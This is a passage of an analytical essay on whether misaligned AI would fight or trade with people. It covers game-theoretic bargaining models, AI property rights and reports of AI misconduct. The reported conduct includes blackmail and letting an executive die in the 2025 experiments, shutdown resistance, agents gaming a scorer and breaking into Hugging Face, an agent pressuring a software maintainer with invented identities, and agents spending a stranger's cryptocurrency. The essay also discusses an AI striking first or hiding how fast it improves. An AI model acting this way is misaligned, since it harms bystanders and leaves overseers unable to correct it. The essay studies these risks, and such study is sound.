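Suppose there are two periods, each with a prize worth 1. If the two sides fight in the first period, the winner gets both prizes, and each side again loses 0.05 from fighting. The AI's chance of winning is 0.2 in the first period but will be 0.9 in the second.

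If people fight now, their expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 − 0.05 = 1.55. If they wait, they can at best keep the whole first prize, worth 1. In the second period the AI could get 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 by fighting, so it will leave people at most 0.15. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.15 to people, so they do better to attack at once.

Both sides would have preferred a deal. The AI expects only 0.2 × 2 − 0.05 = 0.35 from an early war. If people kept the first prize and 0.6 of the second, they would have 1.6 and the AI would have 0.4, which is more than either expects from fighting. But the AI would have to accept 0.4 in the second period, when it could get 0.85 by force. It could sincerely promise to accept 0.4, but people would have no way to hold it to that promise.

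In this example, people start the war because of what the AI will be able to do later. An AI that foresaw their attack would have a reason to strike first or to hide how fast it was improving. The two sides can end up fighting even if each would have been content with its present share.

The size of the shift in power matters because, with these costs, people would do no worse by waiting if the AI's later chance of winning were at most 0.5. This supports one of Goldstein's remedies, capping increases in AI capabilities. He cites Fearon's later argument that rational parties may be able to bargain through a gradual shift in power, and concludes that sudden shifts may be among the most dangerous. He expects AI to produce sudden shifts because new abilities sometimes appear abruptly as developers train larger models, and because AIs may speed up the development of better AIs.

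Some concessions change the balance of power. An AI that agrees to keep an off switch is weaker in every later negotiation, and so are people who let an AI improve itself. Goldstein compares these disputes to the one over the Golan Heights in 1967, when whoever held the high ground would gain a military advantage. Compromise is difficult because a side that wins half a concession can more easily extract the other half later.

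Goldstein also worries that a war between AIs and people would be hard to limit. Human enemies have often stopped at a coastline, spared each other's civilians or avoided using gas, partly because each side had something similar to lose. AIs may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. He suggests giving AIs something similar to lose, for example a territory such as Antarctica. This argument is weaker than his argument about shifting power, because data centres and power stations have known locations, and two sides that wanted to limit a war could agree not to attack them.

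### Could contracts keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein think the law makes conflict more likely because it treats an AI as its owner's property. If the AI's goals overlap with the owner's by 40 per cent, it is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, so the owner will want to delete or retrain it. If the AI resists, the state will back the owner. The owner gets the benefit of shutting the AI down, but everyone who might help the owner shares the risk of retaliation.

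Salib and Goldstein model this situation as a game between AIs that can reason strategically and people whose goals conflict with theirs. Each side can either attack, which means trying to permanently disempower the other, or leave the other alone. Each cell shows the AIs' payoff first and the people's second.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
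| **AIs leave people alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, even though both would be better off at peace. If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 if they attack back and nothing if they don't. If people leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each. Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect people to shut them down.

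Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other orders are possible. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. Unlike Fearon's model, the game doesn't let the two sides negotiate a split, which also makes peace look harder.

A natural remedy would be to give AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Their owners could still make them work almost entirely for human ends. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the game might then look like this:

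| | People exploit AIs | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs obey or keep the peace** | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people exploit the AIs, the AIs now prefer obeying to fighting, and people prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone. This peace is odd because the AIs would gain by attacking if people left them alone instead. It is also fragile. In the original game, a lone attacker gets 5,000, and people can give up 1,500 of it to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs. If a lone attacker got only 3,999, no transfer would work, because the AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation. AIs would also have reason to doubt that people would keep honouring a right that required them to give up so much.

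Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They model a single sale as another, smaller prisoner's dilemma. If the buyer pays and the seller delivers, each gets a payoff of 3. A buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5, and the seller gets nothing. When courts enforce contracts, a cheater gets only 2, so both sides do better by honoring the contract.

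No court could enforce a contract not to wage war, since the winner might leave no court to sue in. What courts can enforce is a long series of ordinary bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked, and later design another. At 3 per bargain, 1,667 bargains are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack. The game then becomes:

| | People attack | People keep trading |
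|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs keep trading** | 0 / 5,000 | more than 5,000 / more than 5,000 |

An AI needs property rights because it gains nothing from a contract if somebody can confiscate its pay. It needs the right to sue because an offer from someone who could destroy it with impunity would be closer to a threat. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted merchants of Jewish descent because they had grown rich through trade and had no legal protection against the seizure of their assets.

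The proposal improves the game, but it doesn't make peace certain. If one side expects the other to attack, attacking is still its best reply, because it yields 1,000 and trading yields nothing. Each side therefore still needs to trust the other, and the less trade is worth, the more trust is needed. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 to each side, an AI should keep trading as long as it thinks there is more than a 1 in 6 chance that people will too. If trade is worth only 5,100, the chance must be above 91 per cent.

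Whether an AI would bargain also depends on how patient it is. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more bargains were needed. With their figures, this holds only for a very patient AI. If each bargain is worth less than 99.94 per cent of the one before, even an endless series adds up to less than 5,000. An AI that bargains once a day could discount the future by about 20 per cent a year and still reach that total, but one that bargains once a year could discount it by almost nothing. The same limit applies if the AI fears that trade will break down for some other reason.

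A more serious difficulty is that the model compares continuing gains from trade with a one-time gain from an attack. An AI that won would keep producing things, and it could use what it had captured to earn more. Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would take people apart once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner. Salib and Goldstein accept that contract rights would stop protecting people who had nothing left to offer, though they think human labour may stay valuable for a long time. Their proposal is therefore most useful with AIs that still need people and are not yet sure of winning.

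They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. These results make the mechanism more credible, but neither side in these cases expected to become thousands of times more capable than the other.

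### Is lawful trade simply cheaper?

Matthew Barnett, who worries less about takeover than many who write about it, made a more general case for peace in a July 2024 comment on Carlsmith's essay. He assumed that taking over the world by violence has downsides, which an AI can avoid if it can get what it wants by working, trading and negotiating within the law.

Barnett anticipated the objection that powerful agents with different values will always have an incentive to take the world by force, and he thinks it proves too much. Almost no one else on Earth fully shares his values, and the rest of the world could easily overpower him, yet it has not violently disempowered him. If different values and superior power were enough to produce violence, history would contain far more attempted takeovers.

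The argument refutes the idea that conflicting goals lead straight to war, but it is less reassuring when power is very unequal. Barnett is weak compared with everyone else combined, but each of them is about as weak as he is. They benefit from the courts and police that protect him because the same institutions protect them. An AI would share this interest only while it depended on those institutions itself. In Fearon's model, the losses from violence guarantee only that some peaceful split exists, and an AI with a 90 per cent chance of winning could demand at least 85 per cent of the prize.

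Another reply is that AIs might protect one another's property while agreeing to take people's. But an AI that needs allies with different goals must share what they take. In the earlier example, an AI that valued sole control of the world at 100 might value a tenth of it at only 10, and would then prefer a benign alternative worth 40. This supports Barnett's argument if there are many AIs with different goals, but not if the allies are copies of one model that want the same thing. Salib and Goldstein think such copies may act as a single decision-maker. Goldstein also describes how different AIs might learn to act together, first through strikes at the companies that employ them, then by pooling money and setting up their own police. He suggests making AIs with a wide range of designs, since AIs that think very differently may find it harder to coordinate.

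The commitment problem is harder to answer. An AI may trade lawfully for years because it would lose too much by using violence, and stop once that changes. Its earlier good behaviour would therefore be poor evidence of what it would do once it was dominant. Barnett's argument would still hold if dominant AIs had reasons to respect human property, such as a need to reassure one another that they keep their agreements.

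He also thinks a future in which AIs lawfully acquire almost all the wealth would be much better than a violent takeover, and not very bad in itself. So even if he is right that AIs would do better by trading than by fighting, people could still lose most of their influence.

### Paying a misaligned AI to keep the peace

Other recent proposals would also make peace more attractive to a misaligned AI. Carlsmith suggests trying to make an AI more satisfied with its best benign alternative to takeover, and adds that people may have moral reasons to do this anyway. Goldstein proposes letting AIs take part in democratic politics, as citizens of existing states or in a state of their own. Salib and Goldstein also mention a system that would respond to an AI takeover by automatically destroying resources that AIs value. This would reduce what an AI could gain by attacking, but an accident or a false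 alarm could be disastrous.

The numbers used for Carlsmith's framework can illustrate how large and reliable a payment must be to prevent an attack. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 90, after subtracting its inhibitions, and a failed one at 0. If it gives itself a 20 per cent chance of success, an attempt is worth 18 to it. If its developer plans to replace it, and cooperating is worth only 5, it will attack. A reliable promise of something worth another 15 would raise the value of cooperating to 20, and the AI would cooperate. But if it thought there was only a 50 per cent chance that people would pay, the promise would add just 7.5, for a total of 12.5, and it would attack.

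An AI has some reason to doubt that people would keep their side of a bargain. Under present law it cannot enforce a promise, and its owner may take whatever it earns. People would also have less reason to pay once the AI had done its part and they no longer feared it. This is the commitment problem with the roles reversed, and people can address it while they are still the stronger side by changing the law or by paying as the work is done.

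People can secure a deal with a smaller offer while an AI is still weak. If the same AI's chance of success rose to 90 per cent, an attempt would be worth 81, and people would have to offer more than 76 on top of the original 5. But a weak AI's promise to behave well later is worth little if the AI will be strong enough by then to break it. A developer would therefore do better to ask a weak misaligned AI for things it can deliver now, such as an honest account of its goals or help in making its successors safe.

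## What have AI systems done when people stood in their way?

In experiments published in 2025, AI models often blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to shut them down, and in one scenario they often left an executive to die. Newer models from one developer no longer blackmail anyone in the blackmail test. In the real incidents of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as email or a web browser) mostly wronged people who were no threat to them. The agents' written reasoning was usually about finishing a task.

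A person who could switch an AI off or replace it is a threat to it. An obstacle is someone who can't do that but withholds something the AI needs, like a guard at a door. A bystander does neither, but may own something the AI can use. Cases where an AI harms a threat are the best evidence about whether AI would remove humans as rivals, while taking from a bystander is closer to seizing human resources.

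### Blackmail in a fictional company

The AI developer Anthropic published its study *Agentic Misalignment* in June 2025. According to The Decoder, the researchers tested 16 models from several developers as email agents with access to a fictional company's sensitive data. In the best-known scenario, a model learned from the emails that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Without being prompted to be malicious, Claude Opus 4 drafted an email threatening to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown.

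Models from several developers resorted to blackmail. iAfrica lists rates of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4, 95 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 79 per cent for DeepSeek R1. The programmer Simon Willison noted that models from every developer in the study did something harmful in at least some cases, including leaking sensitive information to competitors.

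In the most extreme scenario, a chief technology officer is trapped in a room where the oxygen and the temperature are falling. The agent often let him die by not reporting the emergency, according to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a paper on agents that cover up crimes. The researchers who created this scenario called it "highly improbable".

In both scenarios the victim threatens the model's goal or its continued operation, so these experiments are the closest to removal as a rival. But *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that the researchers deliberately took away less harmful options. In Carlsmith's framework, they made the best benign alternative almost worthless and gave the model an easy way to avoid that alternative. A rate of 96 per cent under those conditions does not show how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary office work.

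The result does bear on whether models have restraints strong enough to stop them. Every model could have accepted the shutdown, and one with a strict rule against blackmail would have done so. Most of these models either had no such rule or broke it when following it meant giving up their goal.

### Models that would not shut down

The evidence from shutdown experiments is weaker. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the experiment Thorstad considers most comprehensive, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent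 of the time.

The models' instructions conflicted, because they had been told to finish the problems and had no reason to think that the shutdown was more important. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When the researchers added that the models should comply even if this interrupted their work, Grok 4's resistance was still 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent only when the instructions said that shutdown had priority over literally everything else.

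Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that the instructions were still unclear. They told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that the reason for the shutdown was that they would be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system.

The second result is hard to reconcile with a wish to survive, because a model that resisted shutdown to keep existing should have resisted more when it learned that the shutdown was permanent. More likely, most of the models were trying to follow their instructions but misjudged which one took priority. This explanation fits Grok 4 less well, since it usually carried on even after the researchers had told it which instruction took priority.

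Thorstad accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will too. But he objects to concluding from this that they would resist even when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. Most of the resistance in the experiment came from one of the thirteen models. The experiment also used only one task, in which nobody could get hurt, so it doesn't show that a model that resists shutdown would harm the person trying to shut it down.

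### Do newer models still blackmail?

Anthropic says no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in its tests, which brings the rate for Claude models down from 96 per cent to zero. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that all of these models get full marks in the evaluation of agentic misalignment. These tests do not cover the current models of OpenAI, Google, xAI or DeepSeek, whose earlier models had rates similar to Claude's 96 per cent in 2025.

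Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, considers two explanations for the original blackmail behaviour. Later training might have rewarded it by accident, or the tendency might have come from pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic now thinks pre-training was largely responsible and that later training failed to correct the tendency. Almost all of its safety training at the time used ordinary chat conversations, in which the model had no tools to act with.

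One remedy was to train models on artificial scenarios resembling the test. This brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehavior on the test close to zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did. Anthropic got the same improvement with about 1/28 of the data by training a model to give good advice on difficult questions, rather than placing the model itself in a dilemma. The company expects the advice training to carry over to more situations because its examples look much less like the test.

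A perfect score alone therefore can't show whether a model has become more reluctant to hurt people or has learned to recognise a kind of scenario. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the first model to get a perfect score on the blackmail test. In July 2026, Anthropic set it to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site claiming that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The false tip went to spam and never reached the police. This was far less serious than blackmail, but the model was still willing to deceive the police to complete a sample task.

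Researchers have also run less dramatic tests. In a follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, they placed agents in simulated workplaces and looked for any behaviour that could plausibly do harm. Agents altered records, hid a change to computer code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was standing in for someone else. These failures don't require a scenario with a villainous executive, and they are closer to what agents did outside simulations in 2026.

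### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents were trying to achieve. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

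OpenAI had given the agents a hacking exam called ExploitGym. Each had to attack a practice program through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the exam.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right flags without doing the tasks. Submitting these flags would have earned them full marks. But they had read the paper describing the exam and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI was not running.

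The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Agents hoped to find records there that would show how the scorer worked, and about 700 joined in. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
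| Getting shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several motives. About 60 per cent of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 per cent mainly by solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

Hugging Face was a bystander. It had no power to retrain or delete the agents, and they attacked it because they thought it might hold something useful. This resembles seizing someone's property more than removing a rival, although copying a file leaves the owner with the original. Hugging Face's security was an obstacle, and the agents looked for ways around it. After the company cut off their access, some of the remaining agents reported the loss to the others or decided to wait. One assumed the service was overloaded.

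The agents did not need to be hostile, or to have a grand or long-term goal, to go after other people's login details and computers. An exam due to end within days was enough, as we would expect from instrumental convergence. Gallow's point that an agent sent for milk has no reason to hoard resources holds only while the milk is easy to get. When the direct route is closed, gaining access to more systems may be the best plan left, even for a small errand.

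The agents knew they were going beyond their task. Wijk and colleagues found one that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another that avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks. A third asked the other agents for consent to email a real researcher and request access to a dataset, and one of them vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). But these concerns rarely changed much. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, and carried on.

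In Carlsmith's terms, the agents had mostly weak inhibitions. They ruled out some methods of attack more reliably than they ruled out attacking at all. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. Agents often tried to evade automated checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people.

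OpenAI chose the inquiry's dates and agreed to its seven questions, which did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances or how training had produced their behaviour. The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind most of the attack, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in it, to read the transcripts. Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on LessWrong objected to all of this and to OpenAI's right to redact the text. If GPT-5.6 Sol was lenient when assessing other AI models, it could have missed some deception. It is less likely to have invented the agents' interest in the scorer, which also appears in passages that the investigators quote directly.

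The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested that earlier training rewarded this sort of conduct. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), he argued that a scoring program that misses cheating still rewards it, which makes cheating more likely next time. If he is right, the agents had learned to put scores ahead of what their developers wanted, and such an agent gives little weight to people who neither help nor hinder it.

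### Pressure on a software maintainer

Later in July, an agent did act against a person who stood in its way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had tasked agents with breaking into a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

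In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people, hoping that they or their AI tools would run harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

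The maintainer stood in the agent's way but could not have shut it down. The agent deceived and pressured him, and as far as AISI could tell, it did so only to solve the challenge. It had no obvious means of hurting him physically, and hurting him would not have got the code approved, so we can't tell from this case whether it would have been willing to.

AISI lists several factors that made the behaviour more likely. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against misuse and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks explain only part of the behaviour. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*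 rightly warns against reading 10 in 122 as a failure rate for products on sale, which run with those filters on.

### Disclosures since October 2026

Developers have since disclosed many more cases, most of them months old. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of its four as critical. All four took place in June. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* describes others at Anthropic. In most of them the people affected were bystanders:

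| What the agent did | What it was supposed to be doing | Who was affected | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | A task that required a purchase | The wallet's owner, a bystander | Financiarul |
| Changed an organisation's internal system and took 147,451 rows of private data | Searching for public information | The organisation, a bystander | Financiarul |
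| Took 24 years of hospital-bed data after a government site had blocked it | A test task | The site's operator, an obstacle | Financiarul |
| Submitted a real government form | Filling in a practice copy | The government office, a bystander | Mint |
| Got past a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia | An internal statistics project | The data's provider, an obstacle | Mint |

The wallet is the clearest case of seizure, because the agent gained exactly what the owner lost. According to Financiarul, the agent asked itself whether it had permission. It decided that it could use the wallet because it had found the details in public, and added that somebody would probably steal the money anyway and that the owner had presumably abandoned it. This is a small-scale version of the worry about indifferent AIs, because the agent noticed that the money might belong to someone and found a reason to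 take it.

In the fourth of these OpenAI cases, an agent that knew it was barred from the internet kept developing a way to connect even after it had finished its task. The exam-passing explanation doesn't fit this case well. It also doesn't fit an event OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control* reports that OpenAI suspects this behavior was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure.

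Mint reports a more encouraging case, in which an unreleased Anthropic model broke off an attack when it recognised that the target was a real organisation and not a simulation. Anthropic called this a good sign but said it needed more testing.

Nobody can yet calculate a rate from these cases. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites a count by the news site Axios, which also found that most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. Without knowing how many tasks agents completed in the same period, we can't tell whether tens of thousands is a large or tiny share. The published cases also exclude any that nobody noticed.

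### Contrived scenarios, role-play and suspicion of a test

The objection that researchers contrive these situations is strong against the blackmail study, which used a scenario built around a single tempting crime. It is weaker against the 2026 incidents, where nobody had planned for an agent to break into a company or pester a volunteer. Still, OpenAI's and AISI's agents were both taking hacking tests, and a hacking test with many impossible questions puts unusual pressure on an agent.

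A related objection is that the models are playing a role. They were trained on many stories in which an AI fights to survive, and a prompt about an imminent shutdown and a compromising secret resembles the start of such a story. Anthropic's own explanation supports this, as heise quotes the company blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. An OpenAI research model showed hints of the same behavior in 2026, when, Mint reports, it wrote itself notes about being freed from the roles that bind other chatbots.

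If role-play explains the blackmail, the 2025 rates are weak evidence of what a model would work out for itself from its goals, and so a poor test of instrumental convergence. The behavior would still be dangerous, because an agent with real email access can ruin a real person while acting out a story. Role-play is also a poor explanation for the Hugging Face attack, since very few stories feature an AI that breaks into a company to find out how its test is scored.

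Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. AISI could not establish when Mythos 5 understood that it was acting in the real world and calls the evidence mixed. Anthropic later reviewed the incident and found the model very difficult to turn away from the attack once it had begun, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real developers, according to the Associated Press. Even if the model did not believe this, an agent that keeps treating people as fictional after being told they are real is dangerous. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

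A model that suspects it is being tested can also look safer than it is. The blackmail scenario has been widely known since June 2025, and a model that recognised it would have good reason to behave well. A perfect score on it is therefore weaker evidence of safety than an unprompted decision to stop, such as when the Anthropic model called off its attack.

### Were they trying to preserve themselves?

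*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* interprets the blackmail and shutdown results as instrumental self-preservation, which it predicts once a model has suitable tools and understands its situation. The blackmail results fit this interpretation, but the shutdown results stop fitting it when the instructions are explained properly.

In the Hugging Face transcripts, some agents deliberately ended or risked their own attempts so that others could learn about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues describe agents recruiting volunteers from among those with little of their computing budget left. One agent with a very large budget hesitated, then concluded that sacrificing its attempt was rational because its chances were probably near zero already. It believed the scorer would disqualify it for having seen a flag too early. Another agent backed out of a risky experiment because the experiment might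 have spoiled the agent's own result for little benefit.

These agents treated staying in operation as a means to a score, and some gave it up when they thought the score was lost, as Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument implies. An agent that valued its existence for its own sake would not have given it up so readily. An AI that accepts being switched off in one situation may therefore resist in another where it still has something to gain.

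The argument does not explain why the agents cared about other agents' scores. Wijk and colleagues found that agents shared discoveries freely and explicitly traded in only a few cases, which they attribute to a general inclination to help peers. If that inclination is common, there is less reason to hope that AIs would have to bargain with one another before they could combine against people. Salib and Goldstein's worry that copies of one model may act as a single decision-maker looks more realistic after July 2026, although the agents also duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict.

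All of these systems still depended on people for computers and electricity, so killing people on a large scale would have served none of their goals. The fact that they didn't try is therefore no evidence about what an AI that could operate without people would do. People were also still able to stop these systems. AISI ended its runs within an hour of discovering the problem, and OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model. But according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, about a week after the attack. Stuart Russell said in November that the agents had taken control of a large part of the company's own systems. A more capable agent could have used that week to make itself harder to switch off.

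## Does the comparison with rich people and low-wage workers hold?

Rich people show that a much stronger party can have selfish reasons to leave harmless people alone. But many of those reasons depend on the police, on workers being useful and on the rich being human too, so they might not apply to an AI. Harmless people living on land that somebody stronger wanted have often fared much worse than low-wage workers do.

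### The comparison at its strongest

A billionaire could hire thugs to rob his cleaner, but he has no reason to. Suppose he has $200 billion that earns 5 per cent a year, and she has savings of $5,000. His investments earn that much in about 16 seconds, so he would gain far more by spending an afternoon choosing slightly better investments than by spending it planning the robbery. Robbing her would not make him safer either, because she could not take his place.

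On this view, humans would be so weak compared with a powerful AI that it could defeat them easily but would gain little by doing so. The AI could get rich by selling its work, and would have as little reason to rob people as Jeff Bezos has to rob someone on the minimum wage. This comparison extends Barnett's case for lawful trade to a much larger gap in power than the one between Barnett and his neighbours.

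If people are harmless to an AI, the comparison is a good argument that it would not remove them as rivals, but a weaker argument that it would not steal from them. A billionaire has to choose how to spend his afternoon because there is only one of him, whereas an AI can run copies of itself. If a copy costs $50 to run and steals $5,000, it is worth running even if other copies earn more. The AI would have to choose between them only if it were short of computers.

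Looking at one victim at a time also understates how much an AI could gain if it were able to take everyone's money at once. Four billion people with $2,000 each would have $8 trillion between them, forty times the billionaire's fortune.

Some AIs may also have no better option than taking small sums from people. The OpenAI agent that spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet had a single task, which required a purchase, and it needed only a sum that would be trivial to a billionaire.

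The comparison also offers no comfort about neglect. Rich people rarely rob the poor, but they often fail to help them.

### What keeps the rich peaceful?

A billionaire lives under police and courts that he does not control. An AI would be in the same position as long as somebody else could punish it. If AIs held most of the power, the enforcers would probably be AIs too, and people's safety would depend on whether those enforcers treated robbing a human as a crime. Police today will arrest someone for robbing a beggar but not for butchering a cow, because the law gives cows almost no rights.

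The rich also need workers. Thompson (2025) builds an economic argument on this kind of dependence and concludes that, under "surprisingly weak conditions", even a superintelligence bent on acquiring things would stop short of taking everything. If people can move from one AI's territory to another's, the AIs have to compete for them. If one AI rules everybody, it has a lasting interest in what they produce. Even if an AI has no such long-term interest, people can refuse to produce more unless it pays them.

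To illustrate the lasting interest with invented numbers, suppose people produce 100 units a year and can carry on if their ruler takes 40. A ruler who takes all 100 gets nothing afterwards, so by the third year he has less in total than if he had taken 40 each year. But if machines on the same land would produce 200 a year for him without any people, he would do best to clear the people off it. Thompson's three mechanisms all rely on human output, so they protect people only while that output is worth more to the AI than whatever else it could do with the same land and energy.

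Another reason for the billionaire to respect the cleaner's savings is that a rule allowing people to confiscate them might one day be used on him. Guive Assadi applies this reasoning to AI in a podcast episode, AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He wants people to give AIs property rights so that AIs come to rely on the same property system as humans. He argues that they would then not kill or rob people, "because that would undermine the whole property system". An AI might also hold back because it could be the next victim, for example once a newer model had made it obsolete.

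AIs' interest in keeping their own property secure would protect human property only if AIs could not agree on a stable line between themselves and people. Slave-owning societies protected the property of free people for centuries while denying that protection to the people they enslaved. The line might be harder to draw if AIs varied widely in ability. If other AIs took humans' property, an AI no more capable than a human could not be sure they were doing it because the victims were human. They might be doing it because the victims were not useful, and then its own property would also be at risk.

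Sympathy also restrains the rich. A billionaire may have poor relatives, and even one who doesn't can imagine being hungry. An AI trained on human writing may pick up some of this sympathy, but the agents involved in the incidents of 2026 mostly had weak inhibitions about wronging strangers.

Finally, a billionaire needs a good reputation because lenders and business partners can refuse to deal with him. An AI might need one for the same reason, but harming humans would damage its reputation only if its lenders and partners objected. They might not, just as banks generally don't refuse to lend to a farmer because he slaughters cattle.

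Unlike the people in the gloomier forecasts, the cleaner has a job, and the billionaire would have to replace her if she left. The comparison therefore describes how the strong treat weak people who are useful to them, which the people in the forecasts would not be. A pensioner is not a good match either, because she usually has savings, a vote and perhaps children who would object if someone robbed her. A closer match would be someone with no job, land or vote who is living on something a richer person wants.

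### When sheep paid better than tenants

In the Highland Clearances, between about 1750 and 1860, landlords in the Scottish Highlands and Islands evicted tens of thousands of tenants, often to make room for sheep. The tenants were not the landlords' rivals, and many came from families that had farmed the same valleys for generations, but a large sheep farmer would pay more rent for the land. Few tenants had long leases and hardly any could vote, so the law generally favored the landlords.

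In 1814 Patrick Sellar, who managed evictions for the Sutherland estate and had leased some of the land for his own sheep, cleared families from the valley of Strathnaver. His men set fire to a house, and an old woman who lived in it died within days. A jury acquitted Sellar of culpable homicide in 1816.

The landlords' attitude changed with the value of the tenants' work. Many of the people they moved ended up on the coast, where some burned seaweed to make kelp, an ash that manufacturers used in glass and soap. While kelp sold well, landlords wanted to keep these workers, and many backed an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. Kelp prices collapsed in the 1820s, and blight destroyed the potato crop in 1846. Some landlords then paid their tenants' fares to Canada to get rid of them.

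Thompson's argument would lead us to expect evictions like the Clearances once people are worth less than the land they occupy. The landlords evicted their tenants to take the land, not to remove rivals, so being harmless did not protect the tenants. The Clearances went ahead even though the landlords had most of the restraints that keep a billionaire peaceful. They shared a country and a religion with their tenants, some of them cared about their reputations, and critics attacked the evictions in print.

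However, they may have limited the harm. Landlords did not massacre their tenants, and many of those evicted received a plot on the coast or passage overseas. Both options depended on there being somewhere else to live. An AI that wanted a single valley could also move people elsewhere, but this would be much harder if it wanted most of the Earth's surface.

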